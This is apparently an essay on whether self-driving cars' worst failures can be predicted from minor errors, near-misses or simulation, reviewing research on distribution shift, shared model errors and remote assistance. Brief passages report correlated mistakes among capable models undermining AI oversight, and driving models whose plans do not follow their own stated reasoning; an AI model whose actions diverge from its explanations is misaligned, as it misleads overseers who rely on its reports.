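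To use this, an engineer measures how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar data and on shifted data, then fits a line to those pairs on the probit scale. Applying the line to a network's known accuracy on familiar data gives an estimate of its accuracy on shifted data. For fog, the line has a slope of 0.870 and an offset of −0.239, so it predicts 88.3% accuracy for the network that is 95% accurate on familiar data. That is about one point above the prediction from labeled photos.

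A refined version was off by an average of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight datasets where the line held, and by 3.9 points on the eighth. Where no line held, it was off by about five points, but engineers can tell when to distrust it because the agreements don't fall on a line in those cases either. The two lines matched closely only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues left the reason open.

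Later work has improved the estimates but has not removed their main weakness. *ALSA* (2025), which estimates accuracy from a network's raw output scores, kept its error below 10% on every dataset tested, while competing methods exceeded 10% on at least one. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on subgroups with a strong spurious correlation, where a feature accompanies the right answer in training without being the reason for it. For example, a network might learn to recognize pedestrians partly by the crosswalk under their feet. The methods still ranked networks fairly well on subgroups without such a correlation.

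These methods could help a company decide whether its software is ready for a new city. They would be much less useful for finding a particular dangerous error, because the networks would still agree with each other if they all mistook the same person for a signpost.

### Where the line breaks or slopes down

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images, networks learn to spot tumors in samples from some hospitals and are then tested on samples from another hospital with different staining and imaging. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. High accuracy at the familiar hospitals was therefore almost useless for estimating accuracy at the new one, as the novelty thesis would predict.

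The linear fit was also weak for one kind of artificial noise. Adding independent noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 photos gave an R² of only 0.44, while adding noise with the same statistical pattern as real photos gave 0.93. Independent noise is roughly what a camera adds in the dark, so this exception may matter for driving at night.

Teney and colleagues looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They trained another 24,000 with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. For nearly every pretrained network, they found a range in which classifiers that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. Four of five further datasets showed the same reversal to some extent.

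Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse pattern because of how they chose their models. When the team plotted only classifiers trained for ten passes, with those from all ten pretrained networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points spread out vertically. Developers who choose the version with the best ordinary score may therefore discard the one that performs best on unfamiliar data.

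Spurious features explain how networks that make fewer errors on ordinary inputs can make more on unfamiliar ones. A network that relies more heavily on crosswalk stripes to find pedestrians may do better on ordinary streets but worse when someone crosses elsewhere.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced the reversal deliberately. They took a satellite-image dataset in which the region of the world partly predicted the right label, added random label errors with a probability of one half, and trained more than 400 networks. The slope was downward across networks that had memorized all the wrong labels. It was upward with clean labels, and upward but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorized the wrong labels.

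Their proof for simple linear classifiers suggests why. Memorizing wrong labels puts a little weight on many irrelevant features. Each weight does little harm on familiar data, but when a shift changes many of those features at once, the small effects add up. In their simulations, more data with noisy labels improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data. A label error rate of one half is far higher than any careful driving dataset should have, so this is better evidence that the reversal is possible than that it is common on the road.

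### What an average can hide

More recent work also casts doubt on the cases where accuracy on shifted examples seems to rise in line with ordinary accuracy. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted examples for a large subset on which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse. To avoid just fitting quirks of particular models, the researchers ran the search with one group of models and tested the result on another.

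Across models, accuracy on familiar chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system. On a subset of 55,000 of those, or 77%, the correlation was −0.60. Both figures can be true if the better models are much more accurate on the remaining images. Suppose an update raises a car's accuracy by eight points on a quarter of unfamiliar scenes and lowers it by one point on the rest. Its average accuracy rises by 1.25 points, even though it has become less accurate on most of the scenes.

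In wildlife photos, the subsets where the correlation reversed included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded photos showed animals in the center of the frame by daylight. On the hardest examples, the correlation was near zero. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples least like the training data, they generally did not find the reversal. Defining difficult driving scenes as those far from the training data could therefore miss some of the worst ones, where the scene looks ordinary but a familiar shortcut stops working.

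The size of the problem varies. In a dataset of sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset contained only 6% of the images. General-purpose networks trained on images and text showed no reversal on any subset, but Salaudeen and colleagues caution against calling them robust, because they may have trained on both sets or neither.

For driving, this result supports the view that the worst failures are new more strongly than the original lines support the view that they are larger versions of minor errors. A regulator could see ordinary errors and average errors in a new city fall together, and still miss a group of scenes in which the software was getting worse.

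### Equal scores, different weaknesses

Networks that do equally well on ordinary tests can perform differently on unusual data. A training procedure that can produce many such networks is called underspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, starting from the same pretrained network and varying the random choices in the last stage of training.

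They tested all 80 on ordinary ImageNet photos, on strongly corrupted versions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
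| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen ResNet-50s would differ by about 0.1 points on ordinary photos and 2.7 points on pixelated ones. The networks' small differences on ordinary photos did not reliably predict which would do better on the corrupted ones.

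This is compatible with accuracy on the line. BiT beats ResNet-50 in every row, as a line would predict. But if networks score the same on ordinary inputs, the line predicts the same score for them on shifted inputs, so it can't help an engineer choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread in a system that detects eye disease from images. Ten versions of the system performed about equally well on images from familiar camera types, but their performance varied more on images from a type that wasn't in their training data. A robotaxi company could face the same problem if it fits new cameras to its next vehicle.

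Underspecification could explain how the worst failures can be new. When a company retrains its network, the new version can match the old one on every ordinary test and still have different weaknesses, so the old version's minor events may not predict the new one's worst errors. The same experiment also suggests a remedy. A company can test several versions under rare conditions before release and choose one that does well, but this works only for conditions that somebody has thought to test.

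### Are they the same mistakes?

None of these results settles the question directly. Accuracy on the line compares the average scores of many models, while the two theses disagree about which particular errors one system makes. Imagine two networks that both get 5% of clear photos and 12.6% of foggy photos wrong. Both confuse dogs with cats in clear photos. In fog, the first makes that same mistake more often, while the second starts mistaking trucks for birds. Both networks sit at the same point on the line, but the first supports the continuity thesis and the second the novelty thesis.

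Published figures on disagreement allow a partial check of something related, which is whether different networks make the same mistakes. Two of the ResNet-50s in the study by D'Amour and colleagues agreed on 84.0% of ordinary photos, on average. They can't both have been right on more than 75.9%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 8.1%. That is at least 34% of each network's errors. The same calculation gives a minimum for the other cases:

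| | Ordinary photos | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s agree | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| Share of errors that are identical | At least 34% | At least 31% |
| Two BiT networks agree | 93.6% | 74.7% |
| Share of errors that are identical | At least 54% | At least 47% |

The networks therefore share many errors even on unfamiliar photos. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous photos or wrong labels, or from the BiT copies' common starting point. Still, if driving networks behave similarly, much of what goes wrong in an unusual scene comes from a stable weakness of the method, which could have shown up in earlier software versions or other companies' cars. The rest depends more on chance differences between training runs.

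Research on language models since then has found that shared errors become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and again found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

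These tests measure question answering, but some newer driving systems build on general models of this kind. If several companies start from the same few models, their cars may inherit the same weaknesses. A failure would then be more likely to appear in many fleets at once and less likely to be new to the industry, since a competitor might already have logged it. This supports the continuity thesis only if companies share their records, and it doesn't show that the early cases would be harmless.

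### Confident errors far from the training data

An unfamiliar scene would be less dangerous if the software detected that it was unfamiliar, because the car could slow down and the company would have a record of it. Koopman's remedy for a heavy tail of causes is a car that detects unfamiliar situations in this way.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a common type of network can be highly confident on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so it divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. If we multiply all the numbers in a photo by an ever larger factor, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the score of each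 class changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the top two classes almost always grows, which makes the network more confident.

When a network chooses between two classes whose scores differ by *g*, its confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. When an extreme input produces a large gap, the network's confidence approaches 100%, whether or not the input resembles anything in the training data.

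*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, however, that image inputs are bounded, so confidence can't grow forever. Pixel brightness has a maximum, and no camera could produce the inputs that the theorem needs. An overturned truck is an unusual sight, but the pixel values in a picture of it are in the normal range. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about the networks' design, but it doesn't measure how often they are confidently wrong on the road.

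Researchers have since found partial fixes. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be less confident on inputs far from the training data, with little change in accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from the training data. Both methods can make a network's output reflect uncertainty about an unfamiliar object, but they don't help the network identify it.

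Besides affecting how the car drives, confident errors can go unrecorded. When software is unsure about an object and requests help, the company can log a minor event, but a confident error that causes no collision may leave no trace. The missing alerts in Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes had a similar effect on the record, whatever the reason they were missing.

### Weather and unusual objects

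A driving system has to do much more than name one object in a photo, so it can fail in more ways. For example, it might miss a cyclist entirely, and a test with one labeled object per photo can't measure that error. But Miller and colleagues cite concurrent work that found similar linear trends for object detection, which makes it more likely that the finding extends to this part of driving.

In Baek and colleagues' data, classifiers' accuracy in artificial snow follows a line when plotted against their accuracy on clear photos (R² = 0.974), almost as closely as accuracy in fog does. A network that gets 95% of clear photos right should get about 83% right in snow. But under other strong corruptions, including motion blur, networks that did equally well on clear photos varied widely in accuracy. A detector's average loss of accuracy in bad weather may therefore be fairly predictable even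 when its particular failures are not.

Artificial weather is also milder than real weather in some ways. Software that whitens a photo to imitate fog doesn't wet the road, affect the lidar or unsettle other drivers. Real fog does all of these together, so a test of one sensor could miss errors that occur only when several of these changes combine.

*UniUGP* (2025), which describes a driving model that combines scene understanding with planning, draws on Lost and Found, a set of road scenes with small obstacles; StreetHazards, which places out-of-place objects in simulated streets; and DADA-2000, a collection of crash videos. The project uses such material for both training and evaluation. Training on unusual objects is sensible, but it makes similar objects less unfamiliar to the network. A good score therefore shows that the training carries over to similar objects, and is weaker evidence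 of how the network handles objects that nobody collected.

### Rare scenes for end-to-end driving models

Since late 2025, researchers have published several collections of rare scenes for testing end-to-end networks and vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text and can describe a scene before planning a path. How researchers choose and score the scenes affects what the tests can show about the two theses.

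*WOD-E2E* (2025) presents Waymo's collection of 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all, showing rare driving situations. It argues that older scoring methods often fail in such scenes. One measures the average distance between the model's planned path and a reference path. If the reference is a human driver's two-meter swerve around a fallen ladder, a model that stops safely in front of the ladder scores badly, while one that swerves slightly too little and hits it scores well. Another method heavily penalizes leaving the road, even when that is the reasonable way to avoid a crash. The collection includes a score designed to judge these cases better.

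This problem also matters outside benchmarks. In the ladder example, the smallest error by distance is the most dangerous, so a company that ranked its minor events by size of deviation would put the most serious warning last.

*nuReasoning* (2026) uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to select rare scenes from driving logs. The model receives 30-second clips from the front cameras only, at one image per second, and scores each from 1 to 10. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed what the car did, such as making it brake or wait. The highest scores go to extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision or a highly atypical hazard.

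That may be a good way to find useful training material, but it mixes rarity with danger, and the novelty thesis depends on whether rare failures are more dangerous than common ones. The rule about the car's behavior could also exclude important scenes. A clip of the recording car passing a stopped school bus without slowing down might get a low score because the car's behavior didn't change. At one image per second, the Tempe crash would yield about six images, too few to show most of the label changes. The model that selects the clips may also miss the same things as the models being tested.

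*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) measures rarity from written descriptions of scenes. A language model extracts the elements of each scene, and an element that appears in few scenes gets a high score. In the standard version of this score, log(*N*/*n*) for an element found in *n* of *N* scenes, an element in one scene out of 10,000 scores 9.2 and one in half of them scores 0.7. The project kept 1,000 scenes after a manual check. Because each element is scored separately, rare combinations of familiar things, such as Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign, will tend to get low scores.

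The project studies forgetting, in which the extra training that adapts a general vision-language model to driving can damage knowledge the model had before. A model might lose its ability to recognize an escaped horse while getting better at ordinary traffic. The old version's record would not include this error, even if horses had often been on the road, which supports the novelty thesis for errors. The August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses shows that software changes can introduce new errors, though nothing suggests that forgetting was the cause.

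Another weakness is that models may not act on what they understand. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) states its main finding in its title. It introduces a set of rare scenes with experts' reasoning and checks whether a model's planned path matches the model's own explanation. The Waymo collection doesn't include this check. For instance, a model might write that a lane is closed and then plan to drive into it. Waymo's car in San Antonio also detected the danger and kept going, although its software may have worked differently.

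This finding makes failures harder to investigate. End-to-end networks may lack boxes and labels, so an investigator could search old logs for the same faulty written explanation instead. But if the path doesn't follow from the explanation, two crashes with the same text may have different causes, and an investigator may miss an error in the plan because the explanation is correct.

These collections could support a much more direct test of the two theses. Researchers would take one driving network, sort its errors on ordinary scenes into types, and fix that list before running the same network on the rare scenes. They would then calculate what share of the harmless errors and what share of the dangerous errors on the rare scenes belonged to a type already on the list. If 90% of the harmless errors but only 40% of the dangerous ones did, the novelty thesis would have strong support, at least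 for that network. Similar shares would give it little support. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although it would not require crashes or a company's private logs.

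## Can severe crashes be predicted from near-misses or found in simulation?

For decades, traffic engineers have used close calls to estimate how dangerous a road is before many crashes have happened there. This is a quicker way to look for warnings than sorting errors into types. If it works for driving systems, a company could forecast its worst crashes from ordinary driving data. Otherwise, it will have to look for unseen failures directly, for example in simulation, or build cars that can get help when they encounter something unexpected.

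### From close calls to collisions

A common measure of a close call is time to collision, which goes back to a 1972 paper by Hayward. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) defines it as the time left until two road users would touch if both kept their current velocity. A car 20 meters behind a truck and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If the car brakes, the time rises again, so each encounter has a lowest value, which is zero in a collision.

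Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record. To apply it to driving, analysts pick a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that came closer than that. They then fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to how far each encounter went past the threshold. For a threshold of *c* seconds, the chance that one of these close encounters ends in contact is

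(1 + *ξc*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the spread of the curve and *ξ* sets the shape of its tail. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*c*/*σ*). When *ξ* is negative, the curve stops at a definite point, and if it stops before contact, the forecast is that collisions never happen. Multiplying the chance of contact by the number of close encounters per mile gives a collision rate.

Suppose a fleet has 200 encounters below 1.5 seconds per million miles, and *σ* is 0.3 seconds. The forecast then depends heavily on *ξ*:

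| Tail shape (*ξ*) | Chance that a close encounter ends in contact | Miles between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 0.7 million |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 5.1 million |
| −0.15 | 1 in 10,300 | 52 million |
| −0.2 | None | No collisions |

If the true value of *ξ* were −0.1, an estimate from 200 encounters could easily fall anywhere between about −0.22 and 0.02, a range that covers every row of the table. A fleet with Waymo's 271 million miles would have about 54,000 such encounters, enough to estimate *ξ* to within about 0.01. A large fleet could therefore have enough data, but it would still rely on the assumption behind the formula.

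That assumption is the continuity thesis in mathematical form, with near-misses and collisions on one curve and collisions a little further along it. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) argues that a near-crash can easily become a rear-end crash if the following driver reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. But according to *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), some researchers regard near-misses and crashes as mutually exclusive kinds of event, and the usual methods don't explain what turns one into the other.

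### How well have the forecasts matched real crashes?

The results for rear-end collisions are encouraging. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) estimated collision frequency from a 250,000-kilometer field test, and the estimates were reasonable compared with crash statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this line of work and found that the approach needed much less driving than waiting for collisions. But the accuracy of the forecasts depended strongly on which measure of closeness the analysts chose.

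Rear-end collisions are also the easiest case, because both vehicles move along the same line. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) concludes that no single measure works for every kind of encounter. For crossing paths, analysts often use post-encroachment time instead, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) reports a harder test at five junctions in Leeds, England. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, and forecast crashes from the simulated near-misses. When they fitted a curve to each hour and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% confidence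 intervals for police-reported crashes, but only three did when they pooled the five hours before fitting.

The match is weaker than it looks and may be partly luck. One junction had three crashes in three years, so its interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. Averaging gave a forecast of 1.79 there, and pooling gave 0.01. The published formula also scales up the chance of contact in a single close encounter without multiplying it by the number of such encounters, and it applies rush-hour traffic to every hour of the year.

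Researchers have begun to apply the method to automated vehicles. Salah and colleagues describe work by Anis and others, who estimated short-term crash risk from movements recorded by automated vehicles' sensors. But nobody seems to have used the method to forecast a robotaxi fleet's serious crashes and then checked the forecast against later crashes.

Such a forecast would also have to predict harm, not just contact. A near-miss of 0.2 seconds in a parking lot has much less potential for harm than one on a freeway. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking dangers but not for estimating absolute risk, partly because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It adds that extreme value forecasts rely on assumptions about the tail of the distribution that are hard to verify.

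### When a crash is not an extreme near-miss

The method works best when the driver, human or machine, has seen the hazard and is trying to avoid it. The driver may brake a little late or too gently, and the remaining gap varies smoothly from comfortable to zero. A system that hasn't detected the hazard doesn't brake at all, so the gaps in its encounters don't follow the same pattern.

Suppose a car fails to detect a person walking a bicycle across its path at 1.4 meters per second. The car is 2 meters wide and the bicycle about 1.7 meters long, so the person and bicycle are in the way for about 2.6 seconds. If the car arrives at a random moment and never reacts, it hits them during those 2.6 seconds and has a near-miss in the two seconds before or after. That makes about three near-misses for every two collisions, compared with about 1,000 near-misses per collision in the second row of the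 table. The chance that a collision comes before any near-miss is 40%.

A stopped truck is worse because it doesn't move out of the way. If the software never detects the truck, the car will hit it unless a human takes over or the car happens to change lanes. Errors in responding to a collision, as in the San Francisco dragging, don't produce near-misses either.

Time to collision also misses some dangerous situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet. If one car follows 5 meters behind another and both are traveling at 65 mph, the gap isn't closing, so time to collision is undefined. But if the car in front brakes hard, a crash is almost certain. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that such states never enter the tail from which extreme value theory extrapolates.

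A company could avoid part of the problem by measuring how close its software came to an error, instead of how close the car came to an object. Betschinske and colleagues describe proposals of this kind for emergency braking, in which analysts record how close the system came to braking for no reason, then extrapolate to estimate how often it will do so. A similar measure for missed hazards might record how late the software detected each pedestrian, including those who were never in danger. Outsiders couldn't use this measure because it needs data from inside the system. It also still assumes that a complete miss is an extreme case of late detection.

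### Making danger common in simulation

A company can also try to cause crashes in simulation instead of extrapolating to them. This is slow in realistic simulated traffic because almost nothing dangerous happens. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made dangerous events more common while keeping track of how rare they really are. Most vehicles in their simulation drive normally, but at selected moments a trained network makes one of them do something awkward, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

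The method corrects for this by giving each run a weight. If *P* is the probability of a run in normal traffic and *q* is its probability in the hostile simulation, then

crash rate ≈ (sum of *P*/*q* over the runs that crashed) / (number of runs).

For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 100,000 opportunities on real roads but one of every 100 in the simulation, a simulated crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

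Feng and colleagues taught the network when to interfere by discarding the moments when no crash was near and training it on the rest. This reduces the noise that Liu and Feng attribute to the "curse of rarity." On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 runs to reach a precision that would have taken 190 million runs in normal traffic, which made it about 2,100 times faster. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The first track needed 156 runs instead of an estimated 25 million, and the second needed 117 instead of an estimated 21 million, so both tests were more than 100,000 times faster.

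Related methods can find failures in commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a planner for self-driving trucks in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. A learning program that searched for harmful errors caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, though it tended to repeat similar patterns. A second search caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but with more varied and much more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck could no longer have stopped in time, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

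Like extreme value theory, both searches used near-misses as a guide to collisions, by favoring runs in which the truck came closer to the other vehicle. Subset simulation, which *From Research to Practice* (2026) recommends for estimating rare failures, also moves toward failure through a series of increasingly dangerous situations. If a failure has no near-misses around it, there is nothing to guide the search, and finding it takes luck or a great many runs.

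Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, found a fault of this kind in Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site, the car sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another vehicle edged in at one particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after hearing about it. In another case, the car stopped in an intersection to yield to a vehicle that was facing a red light, because Autoware's path prediction ignored traffic lights. The testers hadn't known about this limitation, which was already documented in Autoware's manual.

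The same tests put Autoware's crash rate at about three per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so its failures may not resemble those of a commercial robotaxi. Still, the testers could have predicted a death like Elaine Herzberg's in Tempe without any record of minor crashes, because Autoware never hit a pedestrian in tests at a crosswalk but had a collision in 79% of those where someone crossed elsewhere.

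### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator is limited to what its makers or their data put into it. The formula for weighting runs gives the right answer only if every run that could end in a crash has some chance of occurring in the simulation. Weights can correct for a simulator in which mattresses fall off trucks too often or too rarely, but not for one that has no mattresses.

Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other road users, and suggest adding weather later. None of their simulated vehicles could brake harder than 4 m/s², although hard braking on a real road can reach 7 m/s² or more. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree with their model of normal traffic. If that model doesn't match real traffic, the estimates will be wrong however many simulations they run.

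The 2026 Autoware tests left out more, because Liu, Wang and colleagues skipped the perception software and gave Autoware the true position of every object. Errors like the changing labels in Tempe therefore could not have appeared. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the simulation method builds in known human errors and their contributions to each type of crash. The close match between simulated and real human crash rates, which Liu, Wang and colleagues present as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, therefore shows that the calibration worked. It is weaker evidence that the simulation would reveal an unfamiliar kind of crash.

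Simulation can miss a failure even in a scenario that the simulator contains. Testers run a sample of speeds and distances and assume that the car behaves similarly in between, but Betschinske and colleagues report that it doesn't always do so. For example, the car with the roundabout fault would have passed a test with the other vehicle in a slightly different position.

Newer simulators learn from recordings instead of following hand-written rules. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide how simulated road users behave. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic, but it also keeps them close to past crashes, which mostly happened to human drivers. A robotaxi's unusual errors, such as pulling over with someone underneath it, would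 be hard to find this way.

World models, networks that generate a scene and predict how it will change, may be able to go further by simulating events that a company's cars have never recorded. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and says it can generate camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The objection about missing data is weaker here because Genie 3 learned about much more than driving.

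A person or program still has to specify the elephant. Simulated lidar data are also hard to check without a real recording to compare them with. The Leeds experiment suggests that this matters, because its learned traffic model produced realistic near-misses, which were common in its training data, but its crashes were far from realistic. Liu, Prato and Markkula got no crashes at three of the five junctions, and rates equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 a year at the other two, where the real rates were 0.67 and 2.67. The figure of 1,752 came from a single crash in five simulated hours. That model was much simpler than Waymo's, but any learned simulator is likely to be least reliable for events that were rare in its training data.

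Thinking of a scenario doesn't guarantee the car will handle it, either. In February 2026, Gizmodo listed flood water among the dangers Waymo planned to simulate. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into the flood in San Antonio. Waymo may not have run the flood scenes by then, or the simulated cars may have driven through water that the simulator treated as shallow.

Testers can use simulation to find errors that no car has ever made on a road, and some already have. An error can therefore be predictable even if it is not on record. Testers are much less likely to find an error that depends on a gap in both the driving software and the simulator. Such gaps could be common if a company trains both on the same recordings.

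### Recognizing an unfamiliar scene

Koopman's remedy for a heavy tail of causes was a car that can recognize unfamiliar situations. This requires a detector that compares sensor data with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

Koopman distinguishes scenes that lie far from all the training data from scenes that lie between groups of training examples. If software has been trained on dry roads and rainy ones, a frozen road is the first kind and a road still damp after rain is the second. The frozen road should be easier to detect as unfamiliar, because the damp road resembles both groups and the software may treat it as dry. A new combination of familiar things, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign, may be even harder to detect, since every part of the scene looks ordinary.

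Detectors also have to trade off false alarms against missed hazards, as emergency braking systems do. Suppose a car meets a dangerously unfamiliar scene once per 10,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is once in 1.44 million seconds of driving. A detector that gives one false alarm per 10,000 seconds produces 144 false alarms for each real case. If it catches 90% of the real cases, only about one alarm in 160 is real.

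A fleet of 1,000 cars would produce 360 false alarms an hour, which three people could handle if each alarm took 30 seconds. The greater risk is that people who see 160 harmless scenes for every dangerous one will stop looking carefully, as Uber's test operators did when they rarely had to intervene.

Neural networks can be confident when they are wrong, which makes detection harder, and Koopman calls detection "far from a solved problem". Ed Olson of May Mobility is more hopeful about software that can reason. He told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old with six hours of lessons can work out how to handle a new situation, and that cars able to reason about human behavior would need much less data. Such cars would still have to notice when their usual response is wrong.

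### Asking a human for help

When a robotaxi notices an edge case, it usually asks a person for help. Koopman argues that companies have in effect admitted that they can't train for every edge case, and now rely on remote assistants for the common sense their software lacks. He thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without this help, except within very tight limits, so companies should treat the assistants as part of the safety system, not as optional advisers.

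He lists four conditions for remote assistance to work. The car must detect when to request help. The assistant must understand the scene, which may require replaying the moments before the request, and must have enough time and control over the car to resolve the problem. Assistants must also rarely be wrong, because the car cannot catch their mistakes. If each condition held in 90% of dangerous surprises, independently of the others, remote assistance would resolve only about 66% of them.

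Earlier cases show how the later conditions can fail. In Austin, an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus, and in San Francisco, Cruise's staff connected too late to stop the car from dragging the pedestrian. There would have been even less time in Tempe, where the software recognized the emergency only about a second before impact. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds just to understand what is happening. Remote help is useful when a car can stop and wait for it, as at a confusing lane closure, but not when a person appears in front of a car moving at 40 mph.

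The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a car never requests help when its software is highly confident in a wrong prediction. The software in the Tempe car repeatedly predicted a harmless path for the pedestrian, so it would not have triggered a request until it was too late. More or better-trained assistants would not have changed that.

Confident errors also don't trigger a request for help, so engineers have no request to study. If assistants safely resolve most of the situations that do trigger one, errors made without a request will cause a growing share of the remaining severe crashes.
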